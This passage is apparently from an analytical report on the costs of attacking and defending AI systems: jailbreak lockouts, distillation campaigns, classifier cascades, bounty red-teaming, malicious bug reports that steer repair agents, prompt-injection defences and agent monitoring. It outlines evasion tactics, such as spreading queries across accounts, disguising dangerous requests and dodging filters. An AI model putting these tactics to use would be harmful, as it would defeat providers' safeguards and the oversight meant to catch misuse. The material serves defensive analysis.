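| Safeguards flag only 10% of attempts | 10 | $250 |
| Provider allows 30 flags | 27 | $590 |

Attackers have several ways to move down this table. One is to develop jailbreaks on openly available models and then use them on commercial ones, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) noted in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The commercial provider then has few flags to count.

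Attackers can also send queries that look innocent. Companies do this when they extract a rival's abilities through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of 667 exchanges per account. If each account had cost $20, accounts would have added only 3 cents to each exchange, compared with $1.60 per attempt in the example above. Anthropic reports that resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

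Later campaigns were larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that a campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Even if every account had lasted only a day, buying them at $20 each would have added between 2 and 3 cents to the cost of each exchange.

Bans work poorly against distillation because a single query seldom looks suspicious, and the pattern appears only across many accounts. Closing accounts one by one therefore costs the attacker little, but closing a network of 20,000 accounts together could cost them $400,000, at $20 per account. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic reports that it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately, and that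 it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse.

Strict lockouts also affect honest users. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, since automatically generated jailbreaks often read like gibberish. It stopped the standard attack but also flagged about one ordinary prompt in eleven. They considered rejecting that many ordinary prompts untenable, but thought the filter could still help identify malicious users.

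Closing an account after ten flags in total would also fail at that job, because the average honest user would reach ten after about 113 prompts. The provider could instead close an account when the filter flags 30 of its last 100 prompts. Honest users would average about 9 flags per 100 and would almost never reach 30 by chance. An attacker with 80% of prompts flagged would reach 30 after about 38 prompts. But allowing 30 flags cuts the attacker's cost from $1,650 to $590. The rule also doesn't protect honest people whose work is unusual. A toxicologist may set off a chemical weapons filter every day, and counting flags over more prompts wouldn't show that the work is legitimate.

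Even rare mistaken bans can cost the provider more than the lockout costs an attacker. Suppose a service has a million honest customers who each pay $240 a year, and it wrongly bans 1 in 1,000 of them. It loses $240,000 a year in revenue, as much as the lockout would add to the costs of 150 attackers in the original example. The lockout may still be worthwhile if the attacks would do serious harm, but it's a poor way to stop petty abuse.

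### Charging more for suspicious queries

In the lockout example, an unflagged query costs the attacker 5 cents and a flagged one effectively costs $2.05. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued for costing the two separately in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, when researchers still judged attacks on image classifiers by total queries. They estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

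They tested two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The standard attack took 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A version designed to avoid flags took 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. On a platform that restricts accounts after seven flags, the standard attack would use up 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. At the prices in the lockout example, the attacks would cost about $511 and $256 in total. Anyone who counted only queries would wrongly conclude that the standard attack was cheaper, at $11 against $16.

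Two later papers disputed parts of this. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argued that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, so attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues called stealthy might still fail. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) pointed out that unflagged queries also add to an attack's cost. Some stealthy attacks made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flags might use up 10 accounts, but with a limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, the million unflagged queries would take about 400. By minimising the total cost instead of the number of flags, Salmani and colleagues cut the cost of attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

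Attackers choose their mix of queries after they learn what each kind costs. A defender who estimates a lockout's effect from existing attacks will therefore tend to overestimate it, because the 80% flagged share in the example will fall once flags become expensive.

A provider can also make users do extra computation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) made users solve a puzzle before they could read a model's answer. The server sends a challenge, and the user has to find a string of characters that, when combined with the challenge and run through a standard scrambling function, gives an output starting with a set number of zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, so a puzzle with *k* zeros takes 2^*k* tries on average. Each extra zero therefore doubles the user's average work, while the server can still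 check a solution in one step.

If everyone got the same puzzle, honest users would pay as much as attackers. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore estimated how much each user's queries had revealed about the model, and made the puzzles harder for users who had learned more than a typical honest user would. They aimed to no more than double an honest user's total time. Their results for a model that recognises handwritten digits show whom this stops:

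| Source of the queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user's digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker's unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
| Attacker's synthetic images | 2 million | 14,375 seconds | 276,904 seconds | 95.2% |
| Attacker's own digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

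The attacker with unrelated photographs needed 289 times as long. The one with real digits needed only 14% longer, because its queries looked like an honest user's, and it also got the best copy. The defence therefore slows the attackers with the worst data most. Even the 289-fold increase amounts to about six hours of processor time, or about 30 cents at five cents an hour.

Attackers could also spread their queries over many accounts so that no single account appears to have extracted much information. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested pricing each query on its own to prevent this, but left the idea for future work.

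Developments since then have favoured attackers who have realistic data. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Xiaomi recorded its own customers' conversations and coding sessions and replayed them to Claude, sending more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts. Calibrated puzzles would barely slow down such queries, because they began as honest work.

Some newer defences reduce the attacker's gain rather than raise the attacker's cost. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training other models. In a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could do more damage than an open refusal.

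### Inputs that are expensive to manipulate

Attackers can change text and uploaded files with almost no effort, whereas each attempt to fool a camera takes physical work. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that video gives defenders a further advantage. A vision model's answer about an object designed to fool it often changed from one frame to the next. They suggested that defenders treat this inconsistency as a possible sign of attack.

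Suppose a printed pattern fools the camera on a gate in 60% of frames, and the gate opens only when 10 frames in a row agree. If the frames were independent, the pattern would work with probability 0.6^10, about 0.6%, or once in 165 visits. At 30 frames a second, the check would delay each visitor by a third of a second. The attacker would have to keep returning to the gate, where a guard might notice them.

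But consecutive frames are usually similar, so the attacker's real chance of success would be higher. A better pattern would also remove most of the test's benefit. If it fooled the camera in 95% of frames, it would pass the test about 60% of the time, even if the frames were independent.

Adding a different kind of sensor may be more effective. A single object then has to fool a camera and a depth sensor at once, so the attacker can't solve the two problems separately and combine the solutions. Evtimov and colleagues expected this to increase the effort and computing an attack needs, but they gave no figures and left it to future research to compare the attacker's extra burden with the developer's. An attacker who can buy the same sensors can also practise the attack on them beforehand.

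Chatbots have few inputs of this kind, but a defender can sometimes make an easily attacked channel harder to use. If an email assistant reads only messages from its user's existing contacts, a stranger who wants to send it a prompt injection must first take over a contact's account or trick a contact into forwarding the message. The drawback is that the assistant also ignores new customers who write to the user.

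### Switching to a weaker target

Each calculation so far has covered one system. But an attacker who wants an ability and doesn't care which model provides it pays only the price of the cheapest model that is good enough.

When several models can do the job an attacker needs, hardening the one that is cheapest to jailbreak raises the attacker's cost only up to that of the next cheapest, and hardening any other model doesn't raise it at all. Suppose jailbreaking three such models costs $100, $5,000 and $50,000. The attacker pays $100, and raising the cost of the best-protected model to $1 million doesn't change that. Raising the cost of the weakest model to $20,000 makes the attacker switch to the $5,000 one. With gaps as large as those Timm and colleagues found between leading models, improving the weakest would do far more against this kind of attacker than improving the strongest.

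Anthropic's September report describes a switch of this kind. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, and gave up after the safeguards degraded its attacks. Zhipu's staff then moved to another American company's leading model and to Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, specifically because they judged those safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic is reporting its own success here, but the account is also unflattering, since Anthropic still sold one of the weaker targets. A provider that hardens its newest model but leaves older ones available can push attackers to those older models.

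Attackers can switch models or providers quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a campaign by the company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI describes distillers who spread their requests over several providers and use software that automatically reroutes requests when a provider blocks them. The agencies therefore want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they detect. An attacker loses more with each ban if the banned account also becomes useless at other companies.

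Hardening a model still hinders an attacker who switches to another, provided the substitute is worse. Zhipu wanted Fable's abilities and had to settle for other models, although Anthropic's report doesn't quantify the difference. The protection lasts only until the weaker models can do what the attacker needs.

Attacks cost least when the model's weights can be downloaded. Jain and colleagues pointed out that someone who holds the weights can remove a model's refusals with further training, so they don't need a jailbreak. Once such a model is good enough for a harmful task, safeguards on other companies' models can't raise the cost of that task much above the cost of preparing and running the downloaded model.

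Substitution matters much less when the attacker wants a particular victim. A criminal who wants one company's email can't get it from another company's assistant, so hardening that assistant raises the attacker's cost until another way into the company, such as bribing an employee, costs less.

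## What does a defence cost the defender?

Every defence has drawbacks for its owner. A filter uses computing power on each request it checks, and it blocks some legitimate requests. Other defences make a system less accurate or stop it from doing some useful tasks. Staff have to build and run the defence, and the owner pays people to test it by attacking it. A company may also lose sales by delaying a product until its safeguards are good enough.

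A defence uses more computing and causes more false refusals as more people use the system. Building and testing it costs about the same regardless of the number of requests, so this cost burdens small developers most.

### Paying for everyone's requests

An attacker pays only for attacks. A defender who can't tell in advance which requests are attacks has to check them all.

Suppose a chatbot handles a million requests a day, 10 of which are attacks, and a filter costs $0.0005 per request. The filter costs $500 a day, or $50 for each attack it examines. If it also wrongly refuses 1 legitimate request in 2,000, it turns away about 500 honest requests a day, or 50 for every attack. At 5 cents a request, the attackers pay 50 cents in total. In general,

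defender's cost per attack = filter price per request / share of requests that are attacks

Screening therefore costs more per attack when attacks are rare. With 1,000 attacks a day instead of 10, the same filter would cost 50 cents per attack.

This ratio makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because the million requests also bring in money. If customers pay 5 cents for each one, the daily income is $50,000, and the $500 filter takes 1% of it. Developers usually report a filter's overhead in a similar way, as a percentage of the computing that the model uses.

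### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are extra language models that monitor a conversation and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which another model uses to write training examples for the classifiers. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

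*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The team began with a prototype that put robustness first. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, for bounties of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

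The team then built a practical version from smaller models, with a much longer list of harmless content. This version covered only chemical weapons. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

The strongest evidence of robustness and the low costs come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. The 0.38-point figure is also for guarding against only one kind of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

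The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 percentage points is 19 extra refusals. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. Some of the 19 refusals may have been correct.

An average like this doesn't show which users are refused most. If 1% of users work in chemistry and the classifiers refuse 38% of their requests and no others, the average over all users is only 0.38%. The real pattern is surely less extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

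### How a cascade cuts the computing bill

Attackers had learned to make the model write answers that looked harmless on their own, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". In response, the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), at first used an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This needed about 50% more computing than the previous pair of classifiers.

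To bring the cost down, the team built a *cascade*. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate and more expensive one. The first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%. Reducing the second stage's share to zero would save only the other 23%, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

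A *linear probe* adds almost no computation because it reuses the long lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as it writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on it needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

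In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With a first stage that costs almost nothing, the cascade costs about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. The measured reduction was also about eightfold.

The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but some of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which would have cut computing threefold by itself.

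A cascade also has a weakness that ordinary layers don't. The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, so an attacker who evades the first stage throughout has evaded both. Defenders therefore set the first stage to escalate on slight suspicion. A false alarm there uses a little extra computing, and the user never notices it. The two-stage version escalated about 10% of traffic but refused only 0.036%, so about 1 escalated exchange in 280 ended in a refusal.

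### What the cheaper versions did for robustness

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. They defined one as an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Bounty hunters attacked all four versions:

| Version | Computing, relative to last generation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Vulnerabilities and queries | Reported hours to discovery |
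|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 27 (average for four universal jailbreaks) |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 100 (the only universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 33 (average for high-risk vulnerabilities) |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 30 (the only high-risk vulnerability) |

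The computing these defences need has fallen by a large amount, and this is well established. If the last-generation system in this table had the same 23.7% overhead as the system Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add only about 0.8% to the computing needed to run the model.

On a like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' last-generation system to 0.05% for their final one. They compare the final rate with the 0.38% from the first paper, which suggests a fall of nearly 90%. The final system refused more than the two versions before it. Its probe may be partly responsible, because in a separate test a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. If so, the probe saves some computing but makes the system refuse more harmless requests from scientists.

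The robustness figures rest on very few successful attacks. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the last generation, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would still turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer versions combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If the newer versions were no harder to break than the old one, a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the four campaigns as equivalent, although the target questions and bounties changed between them. The safest reading is that the team greatly cut the cost without making the system noticeably easier to break.

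The hours are even harder to compare because they are for different results. The 100 hours are for a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions, while the 30 hours are for an attack that met the lower standard of a high-risk vulnerability. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table therefore shows how the defence performs against people working for a bounty, and a better-equipped attacker could do more. The footnote covers only the two-stage version, so it does not show how the final system would perform against the same experts.

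### When checking costs more than attacking

Classifiers for a chatbot can cost little to run compared with the model they protect. Defenders have a harder time when a message that costs little to send starts a long and expensive job.

Software projects increasingly let AI agents read users' bug reports and write fixes. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) used a language model to write 51 plausible but malicious reports, meant to waste a project's resources or make its code less secure. They sent these to a leading repair agent working on copies of five well-known Python projects. The agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

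Writing a report cost about $0.0003 in computing. The best single filter cost $0.0027 per report, nine times as much, and caught 24 of the 51. Each repair run cost $0.87 on average, nearly 3,000 times as much as the report.

If an attacker sent 1,000 such reports, the bills would look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker writes 1,000 reports | $0.30 |
| Defender screens them all | $2.68 |
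| Agent works on the 530 that pass the filter | $461 |

Without the filter, the repair runs would cost $870. The price of screening hardly matters, because the filter misses more than half of the malicious reports and each miss costs hundreds of times as much as a check.

These figures leave out costs on both sides. The attacker's $0.0003 covers only computing, not the work of designing the attack or the price of accounts to send it from. If an account costs $20 and the project closes it after ten reports, each report costs the attacker $2, more than the repair run. The gap between the cost of writing a report and the cost of screening it also depends on which models each side uses. Przymus and colleagues priced the reports on a small open-weight model and the best filter on a more expensive commercial one.

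The largest missing item in the defender's costs is people's time. Automated review raised security concerns about 30 of the 51 finished patches, but somebody still had to read the comments and decide. If a developer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on a patch, the review costs $10, more than eleven times the cost of the repair run. The project also has to screen honest reports, and its developers have to deal with any that the filter wrongly flags. Przymus and colleagues found that combining all their filters with the later review raised the number of blocked attacks from 35 to 37, but they warned that this combination produced more false alarms and might be impractical.

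### Defences that make a system less useful

A classifier leaves permitted answers unchanged. It can also make the model less useful to attackers, who have to disguise their requests and the model's answers to get past it. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two such disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

Other defences reduce what honest users can do. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* describes attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model sends during shared training. According to the paper, fairly simple software changes, such as rounding the numbers in those updates, can make some of these attacks less effective, but engineers have to tune the changes for each product to avoid making the model much less useful. Defences can also interfere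 with one another, so a change that makes a model harder to fool may weaken its privacy.

The trade-off is clearest for AI agents, which read untrusted material and can act on it. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, protects agents from prompt injection by separating reading from acting. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails or documents and extracts the details the program needs. A malicious email can still supply a false detail, but it can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each detail came from and blocks any step that breaks a security policy, such as sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

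On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, an agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The defended agent used a little under three times as many tokens, or about three times as many per completed task because it failed more often.

Some of the lost tasks fail because of CaMeL's design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't plan the steps because it never receives the email. Users may also have to approve actions that the policies would otherwise block, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. In return, CaMeL can stop an injection from taking over the plan without detecting it. A classifier imposes a far smaller burden but protects the user only when it detects the attack.

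Another defence is to monitor what agents do, which leaves their abilities intact. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI expanded such a system in August 2026. The system covers all training and evaluations that involve tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and every use of a more capable model, Astra, instead of only the riskiest runs. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors.

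This is far more than the roughly 0.8% for the latest Constitutional Classifiers, but the two systems do different jobs. OpenAI's monitors check its own agents for misbehaviour during internal work, rather than defending against outside attackers. The figure also depends heavily on how much work is monitored. Monitoring a tenth of the same work at the same rate would have added only 2% to the total.

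### Staff and red-teaming

Testing a defence is cheap for a large company. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the bounty programme for the first classifiers, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours of testing. The number of hours is uncertain, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from $13 to $29. Spread over a billion requests, $95,000 is about a hundredth of a cent per request. The same programme would cost a start-up that handles a million requests 9.5 cents per request.

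The payouts exclude the wages of the staff who designed the programme, chose the participants and examined their reports. Anthropic also spent the money on testing a prototype it could not sell. Each redesign then needed its own campaign, and the maximum bounty rose from $15,000 in the first programme to as much as $35,000 in later ones. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system alone.

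Defenders have to pay to test the whole product as well as the classifiers, because the surrounding software may fail to act on the classifiers' decisions. During the first programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then discovered that a programming error was letting users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

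Staff who work on safeguards can't spend that time on new products. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its most advanced models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). At a hypothetical $500,000 per person per year, 100 employees would cost $50 million a year in pay. The work they would otherwise have done may be worth more than that.

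### Delayed releases

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed development to improve their safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release, while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

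In September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. The main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, so the delay was partly a defence against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months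 apart.

A delay costs a company much less if its competitors delay too, because its income is then postponed rather than lost. Suppose a new model would be ahead of its rivals for three months and earn an extra $100 million a month during that time. If the rivals' release dates stay the same, a six-week delay removes nearly half of the lead, worth about $138 million. If the rivals also delay by six weeks, the company keeps its full three-month lead and earns the same extra income six weeks later.

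The company can also put idle equipment to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments in August. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise would have fully offset the fall only if Astra-class models had been using no more than about 23% of the processors beforehand. Either way, part of the capacity went to other work, so counting the full value of the processors that Astra lost would overstate the cost of the restriction.

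Outsiders can seldom check how much a developer loses by delaying its work. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case it would have lost little. Another reader replied that deceiving people with such a public statement would be risky, because an employee could expose it.

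## When is a defence worth its cost?

A defence is worth buying if it prevents more harm than it costs, but the defender must also decide how much to buy. The first $100,000 spent on safeguards usually prevents more harm than the tenth $100,000, so at some point the defender should stop spending. Economists have worked out where that point lies for computer security in general, and machine-learning researchers have a simpler test for models that classify inputs. By either method, the best choice is often a modest defence or none, but both methods rest on assumptions that don't hold for many attacks on AI systems.

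### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more than it does now. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack times the chance that anybody attacks. The firm then expects to lose *vL*. If it spends a further sum *z*, the chance of success falls, and one of the two formulas they studied for the new chance is *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β. The numbers α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. The firm wants the *z* that minimises its spending plus its remaining expected loss:

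*z* + *vL*/(α*z* + 1)^β

At any level of spending, one more dollar reduces the expected loss by αβ*vL*/(α*z* + 1)^(β+1). The firm should keep spending until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens when

*z* = ((αβ*vL*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

For an AI provider that expects to lose $1 million a year to attacks, with α = 0.00001 and β = 1, spending $100,000 on defence halves the expected loss, and spending $200,000 cuts it to a third of $1 million. The formula gives an optimal spending of (√10 − 1)/0.00001, or about $216,000, which leaves an expected loss of about $316,000.

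| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $216,000 | $316,000 | $532,000 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The level of defence with the lowest total cost still leaves nearly a third of the loss. A provider that cut its losses by 90% would be no better off than one that did nothing. If the provider expected to lose $100,000 or less without any defence, even the first dollar it spent would save less than a dollar, so it should spend nothing.

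The answer depends heavily on α, which nobody can look up. The best spending would fall from $216,000 to zero if each dollar were ten times less effective, and to $90,000 if each dollar were ten times more effective, because less money would be needed. A provider that spends $216,000 on a defence ten times weaker than it expected ends up about $38,000 worse off than if it had spent nothing. A provider that wrongly dismisses the stronger defence and spends nothing loses $468,000. With these numbers, a provider that is unsure which case it is in should lean towards buying the defence.

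Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *v*^(α*z*+1), protecting a very vulnerable system is so expensive that a firm may do best to leave it alone and protect others. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10% and 70%. They illustrate this with a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, where so many people know about the plan that watching a few of them achieves little. Refusal training on a model with downloadable weights may be similar, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

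### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

The provider in the example spends about 22% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that under either formula this share never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, whatever the values of α and β. With β = 1, the limit is 25%.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the ceiling holds much more widely. It needs only that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one (mathematicians call such a curve log-convex). The proof is short. Let *R* be the loss that remains at the best level of spending *z*. The last dollar there saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Every earlier dollar saved at least that fraction, so the original loss must have been at least *R* × *e*^(*z*/*R*). Spending as a share of the original loss is therefore at most

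(*z*/*R*) × *e*^(−*z*/*R*)

and this expression is never larger than 1/*e*, the value it takes when *z* = *R*.

Lelarge pointed out that independent layers of protection roughly fit this condition if the defender buys the best-value layer first. The condition fails when the benefit of spending comes late. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that enough spending removes completely. Suppose $1 million of spending would eliminate a $1 million expected loss, and spending a share *x* of that sum leaves (1 − *x*)² of the loss. The best choice is to spend $500,000, half of the expected loss, which leaves an expected loss of $250,000. Willemson showed that a firm may need to spend almost half of the expected loss even under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and almost all of it if one technical condition about smoothness is dropped.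 Kjell Hausken had already found exceptions, but only by dropping the assumption that returns always diminish.

Fixed costs matter more for AI defences, because a provider has to build and test a classifier before it blocks anything. Suppose the provider in the first example must pay $300,000 before any further spending has an effect. Its best total spending is $516,000, more than half of its $1 million expected loss. The defence is still worth buying, because it reduces the provider's total cost, including remaining losses, from $1 million to $832,000. A manager who limited the budget to 37% of expected loss would wrongly reject it. If the fixed cost were $500,000, the provider would do better with no defence.

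The 2002 model also covers a single period in which the threat stays constant. Real attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a new technique. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while. In one simulation, 27 attacks per period arrive unprompted and each attack triggers 0.6 more on average, so the long-run average is 67.5 attacks per period. A defender who raised spending during a burst did considerably better than one who committed to a fixed plan in advance.

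Defences also go out of date. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and shows that an expected change in technology can lower the best level of spending. If the provider in the example planned to replace its AI model after six months, and the defence would not work on the new one, the defence could prevent losses for only half the year. The provider should then spend about $124,000 on it rather than $216,000.

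### The break-even share of hostile inputs

The main drawback of defending a classifier, such as a spam filter or a face recognition program, is often lost accuracy. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are hostile.

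Suppose the defence loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on honest inputs and gains *b* points on hostile ones, and a share *h* of inputs is hostile. The defence gains *hb* points overall and loses (1 − *h*)*a*, so it pays only if

*h* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 50, the break-even share of hostile inputs is 10/60, or one in six. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are hostile, the defence corrects 50 errors and causes 90 new ones. If 200 are hostile, it corrects 100 and causes 80.

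This version of the rule treats all errors as equally damaging. If an error on a hostile input does *k* times as much damage, the break-even share becomes *a*/(*a* + *kb*). In the same example, the share falls to 1 in 51 when *k* is 10 and to 1 in 5,001 when *k* is 1,000. The damage ratio can therefore matter far more than a few points of accuracy.

The rule also applies to chatbot filters. For Anthropic's first practical classifiers, *b* was about 81 points and *a* about 0.38 points. If a harmful answer and a false refusal were equally bad, the classifiers would be worth using only when more than about 1 conversation in 214 was an attack. If 10 in a million were attacks, a harmful answer would have to be about 470 times as bad as a false refusal, before counting the extra computing. Help with chemical weapons is surely that bad, but help with writing a rude poem is not.

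*A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't need an estimate of *h*. A model counts as broken if improving it costs more than finding an input that fools it. Image classifiers tend to fail this test, because training takes hours or days while an attack may take seconds. The test is a useful warning about which side can afford to keep going, but it can't show whether a defence is worth buying, because it ignores the size of the loss. A $10,000 improvement may be an excellent purchase if it stops a $100 attack that would have done $1 million of damage.

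### A game between attacker and defender

The break-even rule takes the hostile share as given. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) let the attacker choose that share, within limits. In the simplest version of their game, the defender uses either an ordinary model or one hardened by adversarial training. The attacker controls a share of the inputs and either alters all of them or leaves them alone. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

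The attacker's decision is the basic test of whether an attack pays, with a penalty for failure added. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and earns *G*, and a failed attempt costs a further *F*, attacking pays when

*p* > (*c* + *F*)/(*G* + *F*)

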